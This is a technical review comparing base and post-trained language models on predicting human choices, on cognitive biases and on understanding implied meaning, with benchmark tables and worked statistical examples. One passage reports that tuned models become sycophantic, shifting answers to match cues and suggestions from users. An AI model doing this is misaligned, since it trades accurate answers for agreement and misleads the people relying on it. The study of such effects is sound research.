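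The main comparison covered the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. In almost every case, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained versions did. Binz and colleagues measured the loss in each experiment using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Averaged across experiments, the loss was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

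The gap between base and instruction-tuned models grew across successive generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Meanwhile, the base models got better at predicting people. These models all come from one developer, and most of the increase came between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, so it could reflect a single change in training rather than a steady trend.

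Post-training made models match human responses less closely in every type of experiment, but most of all in reasoning and psycholinguistics. The psycholinguistic tasks include recognising words, judging grammaticality, rating similarity and free association. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on these tasks because they are models of human language, and that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts people use in reasoning.

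They also gave the model details about each participant, such as age, nationality and education. This changed predictions by between −0.02 and 0.02 for both base and tuned models.

### How large the loss is

By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, so 0.11 is very small. If the losses followed normal distributions with equal spread, a loss picked at random from the tuned model would be higher than one picked at random from the base model about 53% of the time. But some people and some trials are hard for any model to predict, and this variation makes $d$ smaller without making the difference between models less reliable. The direction of the difference was very consistent, but the models in the main comparison come from three developers, a small sample for a claim about post-training in general.

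A missing chat template doesn't explain why the instruction-tuned models made worse predictions. Because a transcript doesn't look like a conversation with an assistant, Binz and colleagues ran these models with and without their chat templates. The template made predictions worse, most of all in Qwen3, so they used plain transcripts for the main results, which favours the tuned models.

Format could still affect the results, because the score penalises any probability that a model gives to something other than the permitted answers. If a tuned model gives 10% of its probability to other text, its loss rises by about 0.11 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), even if its preference between E and R is perfect. Reporting the total probability on the permitted answers would show how much this matters. The models also have to predict what a participant typed, and an assistant answering the same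 questions for itself might look more or less human.

### Sharpening

A model can also lose likelihood through sharpening, by becoming too confident in the answer it already favoured. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. If a model gives A the probability $q$, its average loss is

$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q).$$

| Probability of A | Loss in nats | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 | A |
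| 50% | 0.69 | None |
| 95% | 0.93 | A |

The models at 70% and 95% have the same top answer, so they would score the same on accuracy. But the 95% model predicts people's answers worse than a coin flip, as the tuned Mistral did on some sentences in Kankowski and colleagues' study.

Pure sharpening is easy to undo. Raising the temperature $T$ flattens a distribution:

$$p_T(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/T}}.$$

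Sampling at temperature $T$ divides the log-odds by $T$. The log-odds are $\log(95/5) = 2.94$ for the confident model and $\log(70/30) = 0.85$ for people, so a temperature of about 3.5 restores the match. If tuning had only sharpened the distribution, the tuned model would still contain all the information in the base model.

Binz and colleagues conclude that sharpening can't be the only cause. They reason that sharpening leaves the top answer unchanged, so it shouldn't lower accuracy, but accuracy fell on experiments with a fixed set of options.

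The conclusion is right, but it doesn't establish how much of the loss sharpening causes. In the next invented example, the base model assigns 70% probability to the majority's answer on every item. The tuned model assigns 95% to its top answer, which matches the majority's answer on 95% of items and the minority's on the other 5%.

| | Accuracy | Loss | Loss at the best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
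| Base | 70% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Tuned | 68% | 0.99 | 0.63 |

Accuracy falls by two points, as it would if tuning had changed the model's preferences, but fitting a single temperature removes 96% of the extra loss. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether sharpening accounts for nearly all of the extra loss or only a small part of it. Researchers could find out by fitting one temperature for each model on some of the Psych-201 participants, then comparing the losses on the others.

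### What happens after rescaling

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared models with human test takers on 1,053 multiple-choice exam questions, using records of how often people chose each option. The tuned models, especially the large ones, put almost all their probability on one option. When the researchers set each model's temperature to match the human answers as closely as possible, base and tuned models gave very similar results, with the tuned models slightly ahead.

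So in this setting, tuning made models overconfident but did no other lasting damage. But exam questions have right answers that most test takers usually choose, which favours models trained to be correct. Säuberli and colleagues also fitted the temperatures on the test questions, so their results are a best case. Even then, few models beat a baseline that gave the correct option the same probability on every question and split the rest equally. Rescaling corrected the models' overall confidence, but they still couldn't predict which wrong answers people tend to choose.

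Adjusting temperature can't change the order in which a model ranks its options by probability. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, a model that gives "rat" the higher probability would do so at any temperature. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compares adjusting temperature with further training as ways to make a model's outputs follow a given distribution. Further training gave a closer match in ten of twelve models, even when the researchers picked the best temperature for each prompt afterwards.

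Tuned models are also overconfident when they judge their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that when models were asked how confident they were, tuned models' confidence matched their accuracy less closely than base models' did, whatever the chat template.

### When majority agreement rises and likelihood falls

The gains in *Cat, Rat, Meow* and the losses in Psych-201 could both be real, because tuning can raise a model's agreement with the majority while making its probabilities less accurate. In a hypothetical example, 70% of people choose A on each of two word triplets. The base model gives A a probability of 70% on one and 45% on the other, while the tuned model gives it 95% on both. Tuning raises agreement with the majority from 50% to 100%, but it also raises the average loss from 0.67 to 0.93 nats because 95% is far above the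 share of people who choose A. The studies also used different readouts, and hidden states can match human judgments better even when the output probabilities do not.

The effect of extra confidence depends on how much people disagree. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and other questions. Their score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right),$$

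where $P$ is the distribution of human answers, $Q$ the model's prediction and $U$ equal probability for every option. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. (In practice they average the denominator over each dataset.) On a question where people split 70/30, a model that predicts 95/5 scores −25. Where people split 95/5, it scores 100, while a model that predicts 70/30 scores only 44.

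Across 13 matched pairs, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed and lowered them where people disagreed most. The benefit disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means all answers are equally common. For a question with two options, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24.

Hu and colleagues estimate that the loss of entropy from tuning subtracted 1.74 points on average, while the rest of the effect of tuning added 6.46. The second figure is hard to interpret because they obtained predictions from the two kinds of model differently. They used the base models' token probabilities, but asked the tuned models to write percentages, such as "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%". A model that is overconfident when choosing an option may still write a reasonable distribution. In a separate check, written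 percentages worked much better than token probabilities for tuned models. This suggests that tuned models retain knowledge of how people vary that doesn't show in their token probabilities.

### Games and the role of history

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested 120 pairs of base and tuned models from 23 families on 10,050 decisions that people made in games. The players bargained over money, negotiated prices, decided whether to trust a seller, or played repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the game so far, then compared the probabilities it assigned to words such as "accept" and "reject". They correlated these probabilities with people's decisions and counted how often the base or the tuned model in a pair had the higher correlation. They also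 tested games played only once and choices between two lotteries.

| Decisions | Base better | Tuned better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| First round only (three games) | 88 | 130 |
| Later rounds (the same three) | 169 | 13 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won about five times as often as tuned models whether both models in a pair got plain text or both got the tuned model's template, so the format doesn't explain the main result. The researchers counted only the permitted answers and left out pairs in which either model gave those answers less than 80% of its probability. Many pairs appear in more than one game, so the count of 235 comparisons overstates the evidence, but the base models' advantage held across all 23 families.

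Sharpening explains less here than in Psych-201. If tuning changed every prediction of 70% to 95% and every 30% to 5%, the loss would rise sharply but the correlation would stay the same. Sharpening can lower a correlation when predictions take many different values, because it pushes the confident ones closer together. But it wouldn't obviously make tuned models better in the first round and much worse in the second.

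Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning gives models a normative bias, meaning that the models predict what people ought to do instead of what people actually do. In games played once, tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The average for base models was 0.28. People's choices in those games also correlated with the equilibrium, at 0.62, so the bias improved the tuned models' predictions. Over several rounds, people bluff, retaliate and return favours, and the bias makes the predictions worse.

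The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. Later rounds include the same person's earlier choices. A base model has learned to continue any document in the style it began, which includes picking up one player's habits. Tuning may weaken this skill without making the model more principled. Psych-201 transcripts also contain each person's earlier answers, and tuned models did worse there. They did comparatively well on exam questions, lotteries and single-round games, where there is no personal record to learn from. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing losses on the first answer of each Psych-201 session with losses on later ones, or by swapping one player's history for another's.

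### Cognitive biases

Studies disagree about whether tuning reduces cognitive biases, the systematic departures from logic or consistent preference that psychologists find in people. It should reduce them if it makes models more rational.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found more bias after tuning. They tested three kinds:

- **The certainty effect.** People may take a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000, then reverse their preference when the choice is an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000.
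- **Belief bias.** People accept a bad argument because they believe its conclusion, for example "All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent. So some diamonds are transparent."
- **The decoy effect.** Adding a third product that is clearly worse than one of the first two makes that one more popular.

The score is the share of target answers when the bias-inducing feature is present, minus the share when it is absent. A score of 0 means no bias, and a score of 1 means the maximum bias in the human direction. The table shows scores before and after tuning.

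| Bias | GPT-3 → GPT-3.5 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy, expensive target | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
| Decoy, cheap target | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |

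Fourteen of the fifteen scores rose, although some of the changes were not significant. But a score near zero can also mean that a model ignored the question. In the decoy test, GPT-3 almost always chose the last option, regardless of the products. The researchers also scored base models on the probabilities they gave to fixed answers, but scored tuned models on the text they wrote. When the prompt included a few unrelated solved examples, base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned model's 0.29 without examples. At least in that case, the base model already had the bias, and the test without examples did not detect it. The other base models' scores stayed low.

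In the same year, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that human-like reasoning errors had emerged in language models but disappeared in ChatGPT. Binz and colleagues cite this study as support for the view that more post-training replaces human biases with rational answers. However, the study compared successive OpenAI models, which differ in more than their tuning.

The two findings are consistent if a model must understand a question before it can be misled by it. A weak base model chooses answers by their position and shows no bias, a tuned model follows the question and makes the errors people make, and more training on reasoning then removes some of those errors. GPT-4's scores also fit this explanation. With one example in the prompt, its certainty score was 0.20, against 0.43 for GPT-3.5, and its belief scores were also lower. But its decoy score for expensive products was higher,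 at 0.38 against 0.00. This may be because developers train models to answer logic problems correctly, whereas a choice between two phones has no correct answer to train on.

In the follow-up *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) found that tuning doesn't always raise these scores, even in older models. Tuning lowered OLMo 7B's certainty score from 0.00 to −0.13 and its belief score for valid arguments from 0.04 to −0.32, but raised its score for invalid arguments from 0.00 to 0.53. To find the source of such differences, they trained OLMo and T5 each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model.

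Models made from the same base had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instructions. The researchers scored how cleanly the models separated into groups on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by base scored 0.10, grouping by instruction data 0.03 and random grouping 0.01. They conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, but 0.10 is a weak grouping, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining. Tuning could still have a large effect that depends on the base model.

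Tuning makes models much more responsive to hints from the user. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that base models almost never changed their answer to match a cue, such as a suggested answer, while tuned models did. A matching pattern in the models' internal states was present in base models but three to five times stronger after tuning. Qwen's base model behaved differently from the others, and the study excluded it from part of the analysis. Qwen's developers had used tuned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, so it may not be a clean base model. People follow suggestions too, but without human answers to the same questions, a stronger response to hints is not evidence that tuned models are human-like.

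### Training on human choices

Post-training can also make models better at predicting people. Centaur is a Llama model that researchers fine-tuned on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Binz and colleagues found that this fine-tuning improved its predictions on new tasks from Psych-201 by an average $d$ of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). That gain is about two and a half times as large as the average loss from instruction tuning, though it was measured on a different set of tasks.

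Centaur did less well on SimBench. It scored 8.5 and the ordinary instruction-tuned model scored 16.6, though both improved on the base Llama 3.1 70B. Hu and colleagues found that Centaur kept the base model's ability to predict divided opinions, while ordinary tuning helped mainly where people agreed. The two results are compatible because Centaur was trained on laboratory experiments, while SimBench consists largely of surveys and other single questions. They show that one model can simulate people better than another in one kind of study and worse in a different kind.

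*Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) tested whether a model needs examples of human disagreement to reproduce it. The study used short English texts in which about 40 people had guessed each next word, and measured the total variation distance between their guesses and 40 guesses from the model. A lower distance means a closer match, and two halves of the human group differed by 0.44.

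| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.81 |
| Trained on the original texts | 0.81 |
| Trained on the most common guess | 0.56 |
| Trained on all the guesses | 0.50 |

Training on the majority's answer gave most of the improvement, and training on the full set of answers brought Mistral closer still to the human answers. GPT-2, a base model, also did best when trained on all the answers, but its distance fell only from 0.61 to 0.55. The study didn't include Mistral's base model, so it is unclear whether tuning caused Mistral's poor starting score. The extra training also made Mistral worse at factual questions with a single right answer.

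## Testing the understanding of implied meaning

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how context shapes meaning. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves", they understand that the answer is no. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice named this kind of unstated meaning an implicature. He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, and the remark about gloves is cooperative only if it answers the question. Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. "Eddie has three bicycles" suggests that he has exactly three, but the speaker can add that he has ten.

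A scalar implicature depends on a scale of weaker and stronger words, such as "some" and "all". "Some students passed" is logically true even if every student passed, but listeners often conclude that not all of them did, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

Nearly everyone agrees on what the gloves example implies, so it is reasonable to score a model's answer as right or wrong. People often disagree about scalar implicatures, where both readings are possible, so a test has to compare a model's answers with the range of human answers.

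### The yes/no implicature test

Most later work starts from *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022), which tested models on 600 short exchanges. In one, Esther asks, "Can you come to my party on Friday?", and Juan replies, "I have to work." The text continues with "which means", and the model is right if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". Each model's score is an average over six prompt wordings. Five people also answered each item, and the average human score was 86.2%.

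The models fell into four groups: base models, a chatbot trained on conversations, models tuned with one instruction for each dataset, and models tuned with a different instruction for each example. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some of them with zero, one or five solved examples in the prompt.

| Training | Model | Zero | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | GPT-3 175B | 57.7 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
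| Base | Cohere 52B | 58.5 | 63.0 | 65.1 |
| Conversations | BlenderBot 2.7B | 53.4 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| One instruction per dataset | Flan-T5 11B | 60.8 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| Varied instructions | Cohere-command 52B | 60.2 | 72.8 | 75.4 |
| Varied instructions | text-davinci-001 (OpenAI) | 72.3 | 72.7 | 74.5 |
| Varied instructions | GPT-4 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.0 |

GPT-4 scored 86.5%, about the human average, when the five examples in its prompt included written-out reasoning. Ruis and colleagues conclude that tuning on varied instructions is important for understanding implicatures, and that tuning on conversations or with only one instruction per dataset doesn't produce this ability.

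BlenderBot's result is weak evidence about the effect of training on conversations. Its 90-million-parameter version scored 52.2% on questions involving world knowledge, 38.6% on idioms and 36.4% on rhetorical questions. The 2.7-billion-parameter version scored 47.8%, 61.4% and 63.6%. Each pair of scores adds up to 100%, as it would if one version always preferred "yes" and the other always preferred "no". The test can't show what a model that always prefers the same answer has learned about implied meaning.

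A milder bias towards "yes" or "no" could lower other models' scores too, as it can in grammar tests with a fixed cut-off. Comparing a model's log-odds on each item with its average log-odds over all items would remove a constant bias, since the test contains similar numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

This may explain why Cohere-command improved by 12.6 points with a single example. Ruis and colleagues doubted that one example could teach a model about implicature, so they repeated the test with random answers in the examples. Cohere-command still scored 72.0% with one example and 73.5% with five, so the examples had mainly shown it the format. But its base model lost nearly five points in both cases, which suggests that the base model also used the examples' content.

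### What the matched pairs show

Ruis and colleagues identify the base model for only one tuned series, Cohere-command. OpenAI's four "001" models share their names with the four GPT-3 base models, from ada to davinci, so the models with the same name are probably matched pairs too, although OpenAI didn't publish the tuned models' sizes. The table shows how many points tuning added in each pair.

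| Pair | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ada | +5.0 | +1.9 |
| OpenAI babbage | +6.8 | +3.5 |
| OpenAI curie | +14.1 | +8.9 |
| OpenAI davinci | +14.6 | +5.8 |
| Cohere 6B | +9.0 | not compared here |
| Cohere 52B | +1.7 | +10.3 |

Scores rose in every case, which is good evidence that these two companies' tuning helped on this test. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the prompt. Adding five examples to the prompt cut the davinci gain by more than half and multiplied the larger Cohere gain by six. The gains are also much smaller than the 24-point gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 without examples, which also reflects every other difference between those two models.

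The claim that *varied* instructions matter most has less support, because no two of the models compared differ only in how varied their instructions were. Flan-T5 has at most 11 billion parameters and differs from the Cohere and OpenAI models in architecture and pretraining data. ChatGPT and GPT-4, both in the varied group, also had preference optimisation. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the 6-billion-parameter Cohere-command scored 66.3% without examples and the larger Flan-T5 scored 60.8%. However, OpenAI's smallest tuned model also had varied instructions and scored 56.5%.

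A direct test would be to tune one base model twice on the same tasks, once with a single instruction per task and once with a new instruction for every example. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain of the cause without a controlled experiment.

### A broader benchmark

Flan-T5 did far better on the next large benchmark, *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), which has 28,000 multiple-choice questions for 14 tasks. The tasks cover implicature, figurative language, reference and presupposition (what a speaker takes for granted). The models tested included six versions of Llama-2, with and without chat tuning, as well as T5 and Flan-T5.

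The chat versions of Llama-2 scored slightly higher than the base versions on most tasks, and the gap shrank as the models got larger. Flan-T5 scored far higher than T5 and came close to human scores on many tasks. Flan-T5's scores are hard to explain if, as Ruis and colleagues conclude, one instruction per dataset can't produce pragmatic understanding.

The question format probably explains much of the conflict. Flan-T5 was trained on many multiple-choice questions and a lot of natural language inference, which is the format of two PUB tasks. T5 was trained to fill gaps in text, so it may also have had trouble answering questions at all. The Llama-2 pairs are therefore a better guide to present-day models.

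Sravanthi and colleagues also scored each model on its best result from two readouts, each tried with zero and with three examples. This favours a base model that needs examples or does poorly on one kind of question. In Kauf and colleagues' plausibility tests, tuning greatly changed Mistral's scores under single readouts but hardly changed its best score. The small gap between the Llama-2 versions fits that pattern.

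Even a high score on PUB may not mean that a model works out what a speaker meant. In one set of tasks, models chose the meaning of a figurative sentence with the help of a hint. Their accuracy was at least 20 points higher on average when the hint explained the right answer than when it explained why the wrong answer was wrong. People's scores differed by only one point. The hints that explained the right answer shared more words with it, so the models may have been matching words.

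Models can pass some tests without seeing the utterance. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) found that models, all of them tuned, could often recognise an implicature without seeing the context or the words that triggered it. The strongest models matched people on implicatures of "some" and on implied causes in news articles, but models struggled to beat chance on implicatures from recorded conversations. Ruis and colleagues ran a similar check on their own test. GPT-4 scored 48.9% when it saw the question without the reply, so word patterns in the questions don't explain its 81.8% on the full test.

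*PUB* and the Ruis study support a modest claim about tuning, which later work sometimes overstates. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) cites both as confirming that tuned models score higher than their base models on pragmatic tasks, but does not mention that larger base models nearly caught up on PUB.

### Results after each stage of training

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, used public checkpoints to compare base models with the same models after instruction tuning and after preference optimisation with DPO. They also replaced the yes/no answer with a written explanation. In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday and one asks, "Are you going to the gym?" The other could say, "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up", or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean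 yes, but the second is a joke. The model has to explain the intention behind one reply and why a speaker might prefer it to the other.

GPT-4o wrote the replies and the reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked 1,298 items and kept 650. Asking about each reply separately turned these into 1,300 test items. GPT-4.1 then judged which of two models' explanations was closer to the reference. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won by the model from the later training stage.

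| Model | Instruction tuning against base | DPO against instruction tuning | DPO against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73 | 80 | 89 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72 | 77 | 90 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43 | 92 | 86 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 68 | 55 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | 74 | 68 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Tülu 3) | 61 | 90 | 89 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning and DPO both improve pragmatic understanding. The DPO versions scored highest in every comparison, but the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B scored below the base model, so their statement that the same order holds at every size is wrong. Instruction tuning improved the other five models, but this is weak evidence because the same organization, the Allen Institute for AI, post-trained all six.

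The win rates also measure how well a model writes explanations. In one item, a nervous skydiver hears that the staff have double-checked his parachute. The instruction-tuned and DPO versions of Llama both explained that the reply was meant to reassure him. GPT-4.1 preferred the DPO version's explanation because it also mentioned professionalism, although both explanations had identified the implied meaning correctly.

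The judge may also favour DPO because this training may have taught the models to write like the reference explanations. GPT-4o wrote those explanations, and the developers of Tülu 3 had used GPT-4o to choose preferred responses for their training data. In a check on 150 pairs, people largely agreed with GPT-4.1's choices, with Cohen's kappa between 0.56 and 0.73. This makes it less likely that a peculiarity of the judge explains the result, but people may also prefer fuller explanations, and they were comparing them with the same references. Asking each model to choose between two short statements of the speaker's intention would test understanding with less influence from how the model writes.

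On a ten-point scale, the base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and the DPO models generally scored 8 or more. The base and tuned models had the same prompt, which Lin and colleagues designed to make base models answer like assistants. With this prompt, the base models could already explain a good deal about why people phrase things as they do.

### Newer base models on the 2022 test

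Yu and colleagues also ran recent base models on the yes/no test without examples.

| Base model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 75.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 71.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 70.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.8 |
| GPT-3 175B (2022 result) | 57.7 |

OLMo 2 7B nearly equals the tuned text-davinci-001, which scored 72.3% in 2022. A model can therefore pass this test without a separate instruction-tuning stage, contrary to what the earlier results suggested. Tuning also has less room to improve scores. To reach the human average, GPT-3 would have to gain 28.5 points from tuning, but OLMo 2 32B would have to gain only 10.7.

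Better pretraining is one likely reason for the improvement. Yu and colleagues point to the amount of text, which was 4 to 6 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. Recent base models may also have been trained on instructions late in pretraining, as Olmo 3 was. If so, base models now show part of what looked like an effect of tuning in 2022. Some models may also have been trained on the test itself, because the exchanges and their answers have been public since 2020.

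Newer models may also be better at handling the format. GPT-3 rose from 57.7% to 68.7% with five examples, and it still reached 64.7% when the answers in those examples were random, so about two-thirds of the gain didn't depend on correct answers. A new base model that needs no help with the format could score nearly 70% without understanding implicatures any better than GPT-3.

Yu and colleagues didn't run tuned models on this test, so they can't show how large the effect of tuning is now. For a rough comparison, *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the tuned Qwen3 8B scored 80.3% on the same exchanges, 10.8 points above the base Qwen3 4B. Judging by the gains between smaller Qwen3 models, doubling the size might account for about two of those points. The rest could come from tuning, but also from differences in prompts and readouts between the two studies. The effect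 may therefore still be sizeable, and running the base and tuned versions of Qwen3 8B under the same conditions would show whether it is.

### Scalar diversity

Scalar implicatures vary in strength. People usually take "some" to mean "not all", but they are much less likely to take "warm" to mean "not hot". In 2016, Bob van Tiel and colleagues named this variation scalar diversity and found that the share of people drawing the inference ranged from 4% to 100% across scales.

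*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) tested 60 scales with 100 sentences each. Given "The movie is good", a model gets a point if it favours "The movie is not excellent" over "The movie is excellent". Cho compared the probabilities the models assigned directly to the two sentences with their answers to three prompts, which asked for a yes/no judgment or a choice between 1 and 2. The models were three small versions of Flan-T5 and three Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters.

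The two readouts correlated weakly, between −0.15 and 0.27. The Qwen2 models scored very low by direct probability but often close to 100% when they chose between two sentences. Cho concludes that neither readout measures a stable pragmatic competence.

Much of the disagreement could come from the design. "The movie is not excellent" contains an extra word, which tends to lower its probability, and Cho describes no correction for length. One remedy is to measure how much the first sentence $a$ raises the probability of each continuation:

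$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(n \mid a)}{P(n)} - \log\frac{P(e \mid a)}{P(e)},$$

where $n$ is the sentence with "not excellent" and $e$ the one with "excellent". A sentence that is improbable in any context then no longer loses points for it.

The choice between 1 and 2 pushes scores up regardless of what the model knows about scales, whereas the other readout pushes them down. The implicature is always option 1 in the prompts that Cho describes, so a model that always answers "1" would score 100%. In eight of the nine combinations of Qwen2 model and prompt, accuracy was practically the same on every scale, which is what always answering "1" would produce.

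Cho's scoring also treats every implicature as correct, although people rarely draw some of them. This invented example gives the percentage of times that people or a model draw the inference for each scale.

| | "some", not all | "warm", not hot | Accuracy by Cho's method | Average distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 20 | 55 | 0 |
| Model A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 45 |
| Model B | 85 | 30 | 57.5 | 7.5 |

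Model A gets a perfect score by treating all the scales alike, while model B is much closer to people. Cho measures the variation between scales by how steeply accuracy falls from the strongest to the weakest. But a steep fall is human-like only if the same scales are strong and weak for people, and Cho doesn't report how the models' rates correlate with human ones.

Human rates are available for such a comparison. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (2024) uses data in which about 40 people answered each item, but reduces their answers to a single yes or no, on the grounds that 40 people may be too few for fine distinctions. But with 40 people, the standard error of a percentage is at most 8 points, so 20% and 90% are easy to tell apart.

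Both studies tested only tuned models, so neither can show how tuning affects scalar implicature. If tuning made a model draw every inference more often, a study of matched base and tuned models could find that accuracy rises with tuning while human-likeness falls.

### Thinking before answering

Reasoning longer before answering can also change how a model interprets implied meaning. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept each model's weights fixed and changed only how long it reasoned. They asked, for example, whether a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. They tested the words "some" and "or", and with longer reasoning, 30 of 40 open models interpreted at least one of the two more literally. Qwen3 8B drew the implied meaning 28 points less often for "some" and 36 points less often for "or". GPT-5 also became more literal, but DeepSeek-V4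 drew the implied meaning from "some" more often.

The length of the reasoning also matters. When the researchers cut off Qwen3 8B's reasoning after 128 tokens, the model drew the inference from "some" 37 points more often than without any reasoning. The literal reading became dominant only with longer reasoning. On indirect answers like Juan's, full reasoning raised the same model's accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of questions.

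A study that compares a base model with a reasoning model could therefore find that post-training improves or weakens pragmatic understanding, depending on the kind of implicature and the number of tokens allowed. Such a study should report results for the tuned model with and without reasoning. Whether the more literal reading of "some" is less human-like depends on how often people infer "not all" from the same sentences.

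### Training directly for implied meaning

Park and colleagues tested whether further training could improve models that had already had ordinary post-training. Their method, PragReST, needs no human labels and no stronger model to learn from. For Qwen3 14B it works as follows:

1. The model writes 6,000 questions about implied meaning, each with a short situation and a reference answer. It then judges their quality, and the researchers keep the better half.
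2. The model answers the questions with a special instruction to consider what else the speaker could have said. For example, a speaker who meant "all" would probably have said "all".
3. The model judges these answers against the references. The researchers remove the special instruction and fine-tune the model on 2,759 of the answers that it judged correct, so that it learns to reason this way without being told to.
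4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward for answers that it judges correct and that follow the required format.

As a control, the researchers repeated the whole process with a general instruction to think about implied meaning, without the comparison to other things the speaker could have said. The table shows accuracy on three existing tests and the score out of ten on Yu and colleagues' explanation task.

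| Qwen3 14B | Mixed pragmatic questions | Yes/no implicatures | Metonymy | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuned model | 81.7 | 82.7 | 71.8 | 7.78 |
| After the control training | 84.6 | 84.3 | 76.2 | 8.07 |
| After PragReST | 85.8 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 8.14 |

(Metonymy is the use of a related word for something, as in "hired guns" for the people who carry them.)

PragReST raised scores on the three accuracy tests by an average of 5.5 points, and the control training raised them by 3.0. So more than half of the gain came from practice with questions about implied meaning, and the comparison with alternatives probably added the rest. That extra gain is clearest for metonymy. On the yes/no test, three runs of PragReST averaged 85.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so its advantage over a single run of the control could be due to chance.

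The gains carried over from questions the model had written itself to other researchers' tests. Park and colleagues found similar average gains in Gemma 4 E4B and GPT-OSS 20B. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge stayed about the same. By contrast, an earlier method, which used an expanded version of the yes/no test for training, raised Qwen3 8B's score on that test by 2.5 points but lowered its score on the mixed questions by 3.6 points. A gain on one pragmatic test can therefore come from practice with that test.

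After PragReST, Qwen3 14B scored slightly above the human average on the yes/no test, but this doesn't make its interpretations human-like. At least 18 of the 600 reference answers are wrong, including one where "I'm drowning in work" is marked as meaning that the speaker isn't busy, so a model that agreed with people on those items would lose points. Rewarding a model for answers that it already judges correct could also strengthen its preference for them, which would make it less human-like wherever people disagree.

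PragReST suggests that ordinary tuning leaves some of a model's pragmatic ability unused. The model generated its own questions, answers and rewards, so the extra training probably improved its use of abilities it already had rather than adding new knowledge about conversation. On the mixed questions, errors from overly literal readings fell from 30 to 15, but errors from conclusions that the context didn't support did not fall. Park and colleagues started only from tuned models, so their results can't show how much of the ability was present before tuning. Giving the base and tuned versions of one model the same PragReST training would help to show this. If the base model matched the tuned one, a few thousand self-written examples could replace most of what ordinary tuning had contributed.

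## Testing conversation and the effect of dialogue data

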